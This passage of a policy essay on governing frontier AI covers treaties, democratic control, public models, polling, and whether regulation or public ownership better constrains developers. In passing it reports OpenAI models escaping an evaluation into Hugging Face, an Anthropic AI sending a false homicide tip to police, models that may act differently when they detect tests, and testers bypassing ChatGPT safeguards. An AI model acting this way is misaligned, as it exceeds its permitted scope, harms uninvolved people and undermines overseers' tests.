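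Even a vague promise could help if it gave military officers a reason to discuss where AI might cause an accident. But it does not limit what either country builds. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He had explained in September why he did not want to open up American AI to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A country that thinks it is ahead has the most secrets to lose from inspections. Trump would probably agree to inspections only if he became more worried about accidents or less sure of the American lead.

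### Many bodies instead of one

Some researchers think a single authority would be a mistake even if the great powers supported it. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings paper, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer many overlapping bodies. AI changes quickly and raises problems as different as biased hiring and biological weapons, so different groups of countries can work on each one at their own speed. If one group fails or a government blocks it, the others can continue. Countries can also try different rules and copy what works. The paper compares this arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body.

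Supporters' best example began at the G7, where Japan proposed a study of AI in 2016. The work passed to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which adopted principles in 2019 that the G20 then used. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers, and the OECD built a system for companies to report on how they followed it. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group supporting the code, and none of this had required a treaty. But the process can lose momentum without anyone ending it. G7 leaders did not mention it in the final texts of their June 2026 summit.

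Having so many bodies creates extra work. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints that rules with different definitions and scopes are hardest on small organizations, which must spend time reconciling them instead of working on safety. Participants in the same discussion warned that a common rule might be only as strict as the least willing country would accept. They preferred shared definitions and mutual recognition of tests, with each country free to set a higher standard. One participant in the later Brookings discussion thought the UN could coordinate the existing bodies.

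For technical standards, research and help for poorer countries, the case for many bodies seems stronger than the case for one. If one testing programme misses a problem, another may find it. Limits on dangerous development are different, because a developer needs only one country that will let it proceed, and overlapping agreements would not help if that country had signed none of them. Kerry and colleagues accept part of this, since they think no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. For the most dangerous models, a narrow treaty between a few powerful countries could work alongside the many bodies they favour.

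### An authority nobody could leave

A world authority could also become dangerous itself. A company that objects to one country's rules can move, and a researcher can leave a government that abuses its power, but neither could escape an authority that covered every country. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government would be unusually hard to bring down, because it would have no outside rivals to weaken it and its people would have no freer country to compare it with.

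This worry applies much more to MAGIC than to an inspectorate. The power to count chips and report violations does not give inspectors an army or a superintelligent model, whereas MAGIC, as an exclusive laboratory, would own the most powerful models. A halt treaty falls in between, because it would give nobody such a model but would require extensive monitoring of computers, perhaps for decades.

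A right to withdraw would limit the authority's power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a country leave on three months' notice. But a government might be most tempted to leave an AI treaty when it was close to a decisive breakthrough. The treaty could require a departing country to give up imported chips or keep its large data centres under inspection for several years. Those conditions would make leaving less dangerous for everyone else, but also make it harder to escape an authority that had begun to abuse its power.

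## The case for control by the public

Supporters of public control want ordinary people to have a larger say in technologies that could change their work and politics, and might endanger their lives. Diplomats and officials would run almost any international body, so ordinary people would have little more say under one than they do now.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people who call for AI to be democratised can mean four different things: letting more people use it, letting more people help build it, sharing its profits, or sharing decisions about it. These goals can conflict, since a public that shared the decisions might vote to restrict who can use a model. Public wealth funds would share the profits, but not necessarily the decisions. There are two philosophical arguments for sharing the decisions too.

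### A say for everyone affected

If a factory is going to pollute a town's water, most people think the town should have some say. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, argues more generally that people should be able to influence decisions that affect them, partly because decision-makers may otherwise ignore their interests, and partly because having that influence is part of running one's own life. He applies this to companies as well as governments, since national laws no longer control many of the decisions that shape people's lives.

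The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is absurd if taken literally. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will deeply affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Fung therefore limits the principle to organizations whose decisions "regularly or deeply affect" a person's important interests. Under this version, a frontier AI developer would probably have to give some influence to its staff, its regular customers and people whose jobs its models replace.

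It is harder to say who else belongs on the list. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. OpenAI's July evaluation affected Hugging Face only because the models got out, so nobody would have thought to consult it beforehand. Goodin preferred to include everyone a decision could possibly affect. He accepted that this meant "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere", which would require a world government.

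Fung would instead keep adjusting who has a say. If one town builds power plants that poison its neighbour, the neighbour's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions. This works fairly well for pollution or job losses, where people who gain a say after the first harm can still prevent more of it, but the victims of a catastrophe would gain their say too late. For the few decisions that could endanger everyone, Goodin's wider version seems more sensible.

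People might not deserve equal votes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a version of the all-affected principle in which each person's influence is proportional to their stake in the decision. A translator who might lose her livelihood to an AI model would have more say than someone who uses it to plan holidays. That seems fair, but whoever measured the stakes would have a great deal of power.

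Some theorists would give a vote only to people who must obey a decision. On that view, most foreign users who lost access to Fable had no claim to take part, because the order bound Anthropic, not them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) concluded that this principle has serious difficulties and needs to be supplemented by the wider one, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects.

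Fung makes his principle more practical by counting indirect influence, such as acting through representatives. But this also weakens it as an argument for new forms of public control, because a good regulator that answers to an elected legislature might already satisfy it, at least for people who can vote in the regulator's country.

### Dependence on someone else's goodwill

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, begins his argument with freedom. He gave an early version in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996) and returned to it in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). He thinks one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. Interference can mean removing an option, making it more burdensome, lying about it or threatening any of these.

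Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker can say anything, but only with the employer's permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit likened the British Parliament to a "kindly boss" when it repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax on the American colonies, but declared that it could still impose such taxes whenever it wished.

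This directly challenges the claim in Anthropic's filing that its founders are unusually well suited to be stewards of its mission. They may well be, but if their power were unchecked, everyone else would still depend on their goodwill.

However, Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable only when it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others or managing one's own affairs. Losing access to a chatbot does not usually threaten these, though it might if people came to need AI to work or communicate. He also thinks that a party can dominate others only if it knows about its power, so a developer that might cause a disaster by accident puts people in danger without dominating them. His argument is therefore strongest against deliberate control, such as censorship or surveillance, while Fung's covers accidents better.

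The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that if being able to interfere with someone is enough to dominate them, domination is everywhere, because any group of people could band together against you. Pettit replies that an existing group with the power to interfere is different from a group that might form one day. By this reasoning, six AI companies that could collude do not yet jointly dominate anyone, but they might if each knew that the others would back it.

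Pettit argues that people need enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Courts, regulators and sometimes social pressure can provide that protection, so the public would not need to run the companies. He says the state can dominate people too, and a secret national project would be very hard for the public to check.

### Is more participation the answer?

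In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand to involve more people in more decisions about AI. One of his objections is that the demand is poorly grounded because it meets no real need for legitimacy. A state needs democratic authority because it forces people to obey, whereas a company selling a chatbot usually doesn't force anyone. Fung's partial answer is that an employer's power can restrict a worker's freedom as much as a law can. This answer applies more to a worker whose employer monitors her with AI than to a customer who can switch to a rival.

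Himmelreich also thinks wider participation would duplicate existing institutions. That objection is weaker in the United States, which still has no federal law on frontier models. But repairing existing institutions might be better than adding new ones.

Himmelreich also objects that participation uses a lot of resources, which can itself create injustice, for instance when only people with spare time can attend. He adds that participants may overlook moral problems they do not share, and that someone rejected by a biased hiring system may need compensation more than a seat on a panel. He would instead make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight sceptical arguments of this general kind, which they consider plausible at first but mistaken.

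Himmelreich's case against consulting the public about every design choice seems strong, but it is much weaker for the few decisions that could endanger everyone, such as whether to build a superintelligence at all. Those decisions are rare enough that the burden of consulting the public would be bearable, and no existing institution clearly has the authority to make them.

There are four main proposals for giving the public more power, and each leaves a good deal of control with companies or the state.

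| Method | What the public gains | What companies keep | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' deliberation | A considered recommendation, or a decision if the law makes it binding | Ownership, returns and usually the final decision | The choice to hold an assembly and act on its advice |
| Public option | A service run by bodies that answer to voters | All five control rights over their own models | Funding and management of the public service |
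| Open-weight release | Copies that nobody can withdraw | The decision to release a model, and control of the next one | The law on misuse, and controls on chips |
| Prohibition until the public consents | A veto over superintelligence | AI below the forbidden level | Enforcement, and probably the judgement that the public has consented |

### Asking randomly chosen citizens

Organizers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly with 99 members recommended liberalizing the country's abortion law. The assembly could not change the law itself, but about 66% of voters backed the change in a referendum the following year.

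The Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* argues that AI can gain democratic legitimacy only through ongoing, open deliberation with the people it affects. Its examples include Colombia, where academics and civil society groups are drafting a bill. Involving these groups widens participation, but they are not a random sample of the public.

The best-known experiment with an actual model took place in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, it asked the American public to write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

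1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not do the same for race, because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI.
2. The participants used Polis, a website for voting on short statements. It began with 21 examples from the researchers, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. After voting on at least 30 statements, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 in all and cast 38,252 votes.
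3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.
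5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the result. They trained a second model in exactly the same way on Anthropic's constitution.

The multiplication in step 4 protected the smaller of the two groups quite well, which matters because of a common worry about democratic AI. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, fears that majorities would use it to push ideological minorities into line. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a kind of majority rule, but a statement could have majority approval and still fail. If the larger group were twice the size of the smaller, and 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller liked a statement, about 77% of all participants would approve, yet the statement would score only 0.45 and fail. If 86% of each group agreed, it would score 0.74 and pass. The method could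 do less for a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The two models did almost equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

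The experiment showed that a developer could train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. But the participants did not debate with one another, and they had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles, which the researchers left to the model. The researchers also decided which statements were relevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", among others, because a model at the time could not do that, but by October 2026 an Anthropic AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

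Anthropic also made the final decision about which of the public's principles to adopt. When it launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to its constitution. Members of the public had helped to write rules for a model's behaviour, but nobody had asked them whether Anthropic should build or release the model.

Later projects improved on parts of this. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University came closer to real deliberation by bringing together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots in small groups and question experts. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) tried to combine the public's wishes with expert knowledge, so that people could choose the aims without writing technical rules.

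The most useful successor was probably OpenAI's, because it dealt with rules already in use. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contentious requests. It then compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of their criticisms, but it decided which ones to accept. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) call the Anthropic and Meta projects initial steps and propose milestones for judging how democratic such processes are.

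A citizens' assembly could have real power over whether a company releases a technology if the law required the company to follow its verdict, or at least to delay release until a regulator had responded to it. The assembly's members would need access to the company's safety tests, and someone independent would have to choose the experts. Otherwise, the company could control the evidence and get the verdict it wanted.

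### A public model

*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes that federal or state governments fund public institutions to build and run their own AI as a public option. Private companies would have to match it to keep their customers. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer this to a public stake in the companies because a government that owned shares would profit from weak regulation.

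Their example is Apertus, a model that researchers at Swiss public universities built with appropriately licensed data and a public supercomputer. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but consider it much better on transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright. A hospital or court might reasonably choose a weaker model that it could inspect, though most customers probably wouldn't.

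A public AI service would need a very large budget to match frontier developers' compute, though it could be useful without reaching the frontier. For example, it could give schools an alternative that does not collect pupils' data. But even an excellent public model would not stop a private developer from running a dangerous evaluation.

A public option also needs protection from the government that pays for it. If ministers could control the model's answers about an election, they would create the kind of dependence that worries Pettit. Published training records would help, and so would an independent board like those set up to protect public broadcasters from ministers.

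### Giving everyone a copy

Releasing a model's weights goes further than any public option in one respect, because neither a company nor a government can later take the copies away. When the American government restricted access to Fable, foreign users had no remedy, whereas they could have kept using a model they had downloaded. Researchers can also examine an open-weight model, and small companies can adapt it without asking the developer's permission. By Pettit's standard, this independence from developers and governments is a gain in freedom.

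But New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that access does not give people a share in decisions. One company normally decides whether to release the weights, and everyone else has to live with the result. Running the largest models takes expensive chips, so people who already have a lot of compute may gain the most power. The developer can also keep its next model closed.

Wide access can also give people unchecked power over one another. *Democratising AI* gives the example of an AI tool that someone could easily repurpose to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If the developer keeps such a tool closed, it can monitor users and withdraw the tool. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do either, and users can remove the safeguards. The paper suggests a staged release, in which the developer gives more people access as it learns how they use and misuse the model.

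Supporters can reply that defenders get the same tools as attackers. That is a good argument in software, where a defender with a capable model can find and fix flaws first. It is weaker in biology, where an attacker might need only one success while a defence could take months to develop and distribute.

Wrongly releasing a model is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a developer can release a closed model later but cannot undo a release. This favours waiting when a model has a new and dangerous ability. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a model that adds little to what people can already download, as will often be the case with open-weight models so close to the frontier.

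### No superintelligence without consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former chief strategist to President Trump.

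A ban on building superintelligence without the public's consent would give the public more power than an assembly that only advises a company about its plans. The affected-interests principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, supports such a ban because a superintelligence could deeply affect everyone. The ban also keeps options open, since later generations could lift it but might be unable to undo a superintelligence.

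The statement does not explain how to tell when the public has consented. A government could hold a referendum, but a 51% vote in one country would hardly show strong support among everyone affected. If every country had to agree, one could block the rest forever. If only Americans and Chinese could decide, billions of other people would face the risks without a vote. Scientists would also have a veto, and someone would have to choose which scientists held it.

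Refusing consent to superintelligence also affects people with illnesses it might cure, who have a strong interest in its development. The ban therefore favours those who fear the technology over those who want it. The possibility that everyone could die may still justify a delay, but that is a judgement about risk, which the right to consent doesn't settle.

The ban would give the public a veto over superintelligence but leave companies free to build everything below it. Only states could enforce the ban, and because a developer could move abroad, they would need something like the treaty monitoring that supporters of a halt propose.

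### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls can help show whether the public wants control over transformative technologies, but their results are not entirely consistent. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

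Yet when Pew asked the same people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. Many people, then, want more regulation from a government they doubt can do it well. These views can be consistent, since a weak regulator may seem better than none. But they give little support to the claim that the public trusts the state more than the companies.

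In another survey, in spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not, a much better result for the government than in the earlier survey. The phrase "your country" may bring fewer politicians to mind than "the US government". But Donald Trump had also returned to office between the surveys, so the wording may explain only part of the change.

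In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between AI safety and speed. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and about 9% preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. The result is more convincing because Gallup told people that safety rules could slow development, but it did not tell them by how much or mention China.

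When Gallup asked who should make the rules, just over half chose the government and almost as many chose companies working together. People could choose more than one answer, so many may have wanted both. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to do the testing, and about half wanted the government to do it. The preference for independent experts fits Amodei's plan for outside evaluators, but Gallup did not ask whether the evaluators should be able to block a release.

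In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing with people who would never accept it, so it shows wide support for a delay but is much weaker evidence of support for a permanent ban. "Proven safe" is also a condition that few people would reject, even though nobody knows what such a proof would look like.

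All these surveys came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the government cut off access to Fable. The break-in could have lowered trust in companies, and the cutoff could have lowered trust in the state.

Pollsters would need to take even more care with public ownership, because they could accurately describe Senator Sanders's bill either as giving every American a share of AI's profits or as having the government take half of every large AI company. Anyone who wanted to cite the result as the will of the public would need to ask the question both ways, and also ask whether people would still agree if the annual payment turned out to be much less than $1,000.

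## Whether regulation can do what ownership would

Dario Amodei and Senator Sanders both want AI developers to take fewer risks with other people's safety. Amodei would give a regulator power over the companies, while Sanders would give the public half of each one. The choice matters for safety because every law leaves some decisions open, and the owner makes them. It would make little difference if a law could spell out everything the public wanted from a developer and courts could enforce all of it.

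Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private company, using prisons as their main example. The contracts in their model can also stand for regulation, since both tell a company what to do and leave some things out.

### What an owner does in the gaps

In the model, the manager of a facility can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on raising quality. The contract is too vague to forbid the cost-cutting or require the quality improvements.

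A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. It keeps the savings and ignores the lost quality, so it cuts too much. It can't charge more for a better service unless the government agrees to pay, and the model assumes that the two sides then split the gain equally. Because the owner gets only half the gain, it puts some effort into improvement, but too little.

A public manager needs officials' permission to cut costs or improve quality. Officials weigh the savings from a cut against the lost quality, so he has no reason to look for harmful cuts. But he gets at most half the gain from a good idea, and less if the government could replace him and still use it. He therefore puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

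Each unit of effort costs 1, so people stop when one more unit would bring them only 1 in return:

| | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | q′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | q′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λq′/2 = 1 |

Here c′ is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, b′ is the extra harm, and q′ is the extra value of an improvement. The share of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the manager is λ, which is between 0 and 1. Critics of privatization worry because the private owner's first equation omits b′, which means the owner ignores the extra harm when choosing how much effort to make.

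Suppose an AI developer could save $10 million by checking its test environments less carefully, in a way that no rule forbids but that would cause $L million in harm. It could also spend $4 million on an improvement worth $12 million to the public.

A private owner would make the cut. It would also make the improvement, because half of 12 is 6, more than the cost of 4. Society's total gain is 10 − L + 12 − 4, or 18 − L.

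Suppose the state owns the developer and λ is one half. The manager would get only 3 from the improvement, so he doesn't make it. Officials refuse the cut if L is more than 10, and the total is then 0. Private ownership is better until L reaches 18, and public ownership is better above that, even though it produces nothing new.

The example goes beyond the paper in one respect, since Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cut never exceeds the savings. The example also assumes that officials find out too late to make a deal. If L were 30 and officials knew about the cut in advance, they would pay the owner 15 not to make it. But paying companies not to endanger people would encourage more of them to threaten to do so.

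Private ownership with a good regulator could do better than either form of ownership alone. If the regulator stopped every cut, the private developer would still make the improvement, and society would gain 8. If it stopped only a fraction p of cuts, private ownership would still be better than public ownership as long as L was below 10 + 8/(1 − p). This threshold is 30 if the regulator stops six cuts in ten, and 90 if it stops nine in ten. So a fairly good regulator makes public ownership unnecessary for moderate harms, but public ownership may still be better for catastrophic harms, even when the regulator is very good.

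### What the result depends on

The private owner in the example pays for none of the harm. If lawsuits or lost customers made it bear half the cost, it would reject any cut with L above 20, and public ownership would be better only when L was between 18 and 20. Reputation can have the same effect if people can trace the harm to the company. But a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

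Competition helps when customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues think it would work well for schools and less well for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has saved money on their care. An AI company's customers can see whether its model writes good code, but not how carefully the company isolates dangerous tests.

The result also depends on public managers being fairly easy to replace, which top AI researchers aren't. If λ were 1, the public manager would get 6 from the improvement and so would make it, and public ownership would be better whenever L was above 10. This is a stronger case for the state than the usual picture of idle officials suggests, but the state would have to let researchers share in the gains, which ordinary government pay scales don't allow.

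The basic model assumes that officials act for the public. When Hart and colleagues drop that assumption, they find that a corrupt politician may privatize too much, because a buyer will pay a bribe for a cheap sale, while a politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs may privatize too little.

The evidence from prisons is suggestive but thin. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly and thought that different reporting practices might explain part of the gap.

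At a private detention centre in New Jersey, better rules would have helped only if someone had enforced them. The contract let the company running the centre hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, and the company broke the contract's rules on training. When a riot began in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Government officials had been working on the site, but the company had told its guards not to share information with them, and the government agency had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

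### What a test can measure

Hart and colleagues favour private companies for making weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. They favour the state for foreign policy, because nobody can specify in advance what the government will need. Frontier AI resembles both cases, because innovation matters but a government can't specify in advance everything it will need.

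| What the public might want | Can a rule specify it? | Can outsiders measure it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and incident notices on time | Yes | Yes |
| Limited skill at hacking | Yes, as performance on set tasks | Fairly well |
| Safeguards that resist attack | Yes, against known methods | Fairly well, though new methods keep appearing |
| Little extra help for attackers | Roughly | Partly; the methods are still developing |
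| Safe conduct by an agent during a long task | Only in general terms | There is no standard method |
| The same behaviour in use as in tests | Yes, in principle | Not reliably |
| Enough care in the developer's own checks | Only vaguely | Insiders may know but struggle to prove it |

The measures in the first few rows are already practical. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK's AI Security Institute getting past a new ChatGPT model's safeguards in about six hours. They also assessed how models performed on a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

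Testing is much less settled further down the table. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the American testing centre was still asking for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes the researcher Sayash Kapoor on testing agents, which carry out many steps on their own. In his example, a test can confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The British institute is also studying whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

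Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. They would therefore certify a developer's procedures and monitor the developer continuously. That seems sensible, but American prison standards, which took a similar approach, mostly required prisons to have written policies, often without specifying what those policies should contain.

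Public ownership doesn't solve the measurement problem. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a state laboratory could be fooled as easily as a private one. Ownership helps most with the last row of the table. In Hart and colleagues' model, officials can see that a cut is harmful even though they couldn't prove it in court. As owners, they don't need proof and can refuse the cut because the checks look rushed.

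The paper makes a similar point about armed forces. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before dismissing it. A regulator could gain some of this advantage by placing inspectors inside a developer and letting them stop work on reasonable suspicion. Inspectors without that power could end up like the officials in New Jersey. But the power to act on suspicion is easier to abuse, as critics of the Fable order feared.

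### Who does the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests leading models before release but has no regulatory power. The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how companies train their top models, although the institute says it has privileged access to developers' approaches. Staff below senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have turned down far more from AI companies.

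The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year loan, for a total of about $15 million this year. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests CAISSI has a few dozen.

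A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has access to AI models that is better than its budget. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that all five major American developers had agreed to pre-release tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But companies grant this access voluntarily, one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

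The centre has also lost much of its independence. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, though he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

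The White House had also not disclosed what the tests in its framework would measure, Wang (2026) reported in August in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether American testing would catch nine in ten dangerous shortcuts or only one in ten.

Transformer also found that the centre's tests seemed to have little influence on the Fable decision. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and Fable credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none, though some American findings may be secret. More money would help with testing, but it would not make the White House or a developer act on the results.

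### Why regulators drift towards the industry

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can keep out competitors or keep prices high in ways companies can't alone. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and brings each of five large firms $100 million a year. Each firm has good reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, but hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to oppose it and save $5.

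Safety rules for AI would protect a very large number of people a little and cost a few companies a lot. Stigler's theory therefore predicts weak rules, or rules that mainly burden smaller rivals. But organized industries don't always win. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board even though most airlines had wanted to keep it.

Regulators can also be captured through the experts they hire, because the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Rules requiring such sales deal with the financial conflict. Excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would leave very few qualified people, and Burns's removal may discourage others from giving up their shares to apply.

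### A referee with shares

Public ownership creates a different conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a government that owns shares in companies is like a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Cato counts 41 federal stakes, but counts vary with what they include. A Council on Foreign Relations tracker lists 30 deals worth $26.7 billion.

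The largest well-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, days after calling for its chief executive to resign, President Trump announced that the government would take 9.9% of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion, all from federal support already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that the stake came without a board seat or any right to information. Fortune (2026) found that the government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier grant or share in the resulting profits. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026).

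Unlike the government's stake in Intel, its golden share in U.S. Steel carries powers but no financial interest, according to the Cato Institute. The danger with Intel is that officials will go easy on a company whose success makes the government money. They have no such motive with U.S. Steel, but they can use the company for political ends.

The government has a financial interest in Nvidia even without owning shares. Since January 2026 it has taken a cut of the company's licensed chip sales to China, estimated at 15–20% in Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). At 15%, the government would give up $1.5 billion by refusing $10 billion of sales for security reasons.

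Buying shares in Nvidia, as Trump has considered, could complicate the US government's decisions on export controls, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Trump himself holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

The Commerce Department holds the Intel stake, licenses chip exports, houses the AI testing centre and issued the Fable order. If it also held the stakes that several politicians and companies have proposed, it would be part-owner of the companies it tests and licenses. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

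Kalash proposes holding any shares in AI companies in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate those companies or buy from them. The shares would carry few or no votes. Any board members would be independent and have a narrow financial role. The companies would get no protection from competition law, lawsuits or safety rules, and no promise of a rescue.

This would remove much of the opportunity for political interference, but some of the conflict of interest would remain. Politicians who relied on the fund's returns would still lose money when a strict rule lowered share prices. If the fund held equal stakes in every frontier developer, they would have no financial reason to favour one, but they would still have a reason to regulate them all leniently. In Hart and colleagues' model, public ownership was safer because the owner could refuse a dangerous shortcut, which a holder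 of non-voting shares can't do. Such shares may be a good way to share the returns, but the regulator would still be solely responsible for safety.

### What evidence would settle it

Independent investigations of serious AI incidents would help most in judging whether regulation can do what public ownership would. Investigators would need to find out whether a practical test could have caught each failure, and whether the developer's staff knew about the danger beforehand. Finding that tests could have caught most failures would favour a well-funded regulator. If staff often knew about dangers that no outsider could have proved, the case for public ownership, or for inspectors with the power to stop work, would be much stronger. Failures that surprised everyone would support neither, though they might be a reason to develop AI more slowly.

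Enforcement records could show whether the government regulates companies more leniently when it owns shares in them. Researchers could compare the Commerce Department's treatment of Intel before and after the government took a stake in August 2025 with its treatment of chipmakers in which the government owns no shares. This comparison would be harder for privately held companies because, according to Fortune, there are no public securities filings for the government's stakes in them.

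## Whether developers hold back when rivals do not

Regulation and public ownership would both matter less if developers voluntarily stopped whenever a model looked dangerous. Several have promised to do so. But if one company stops and a rival carries on, the first may lose its lead without making anyone safer.

### A race in which safety costs speed

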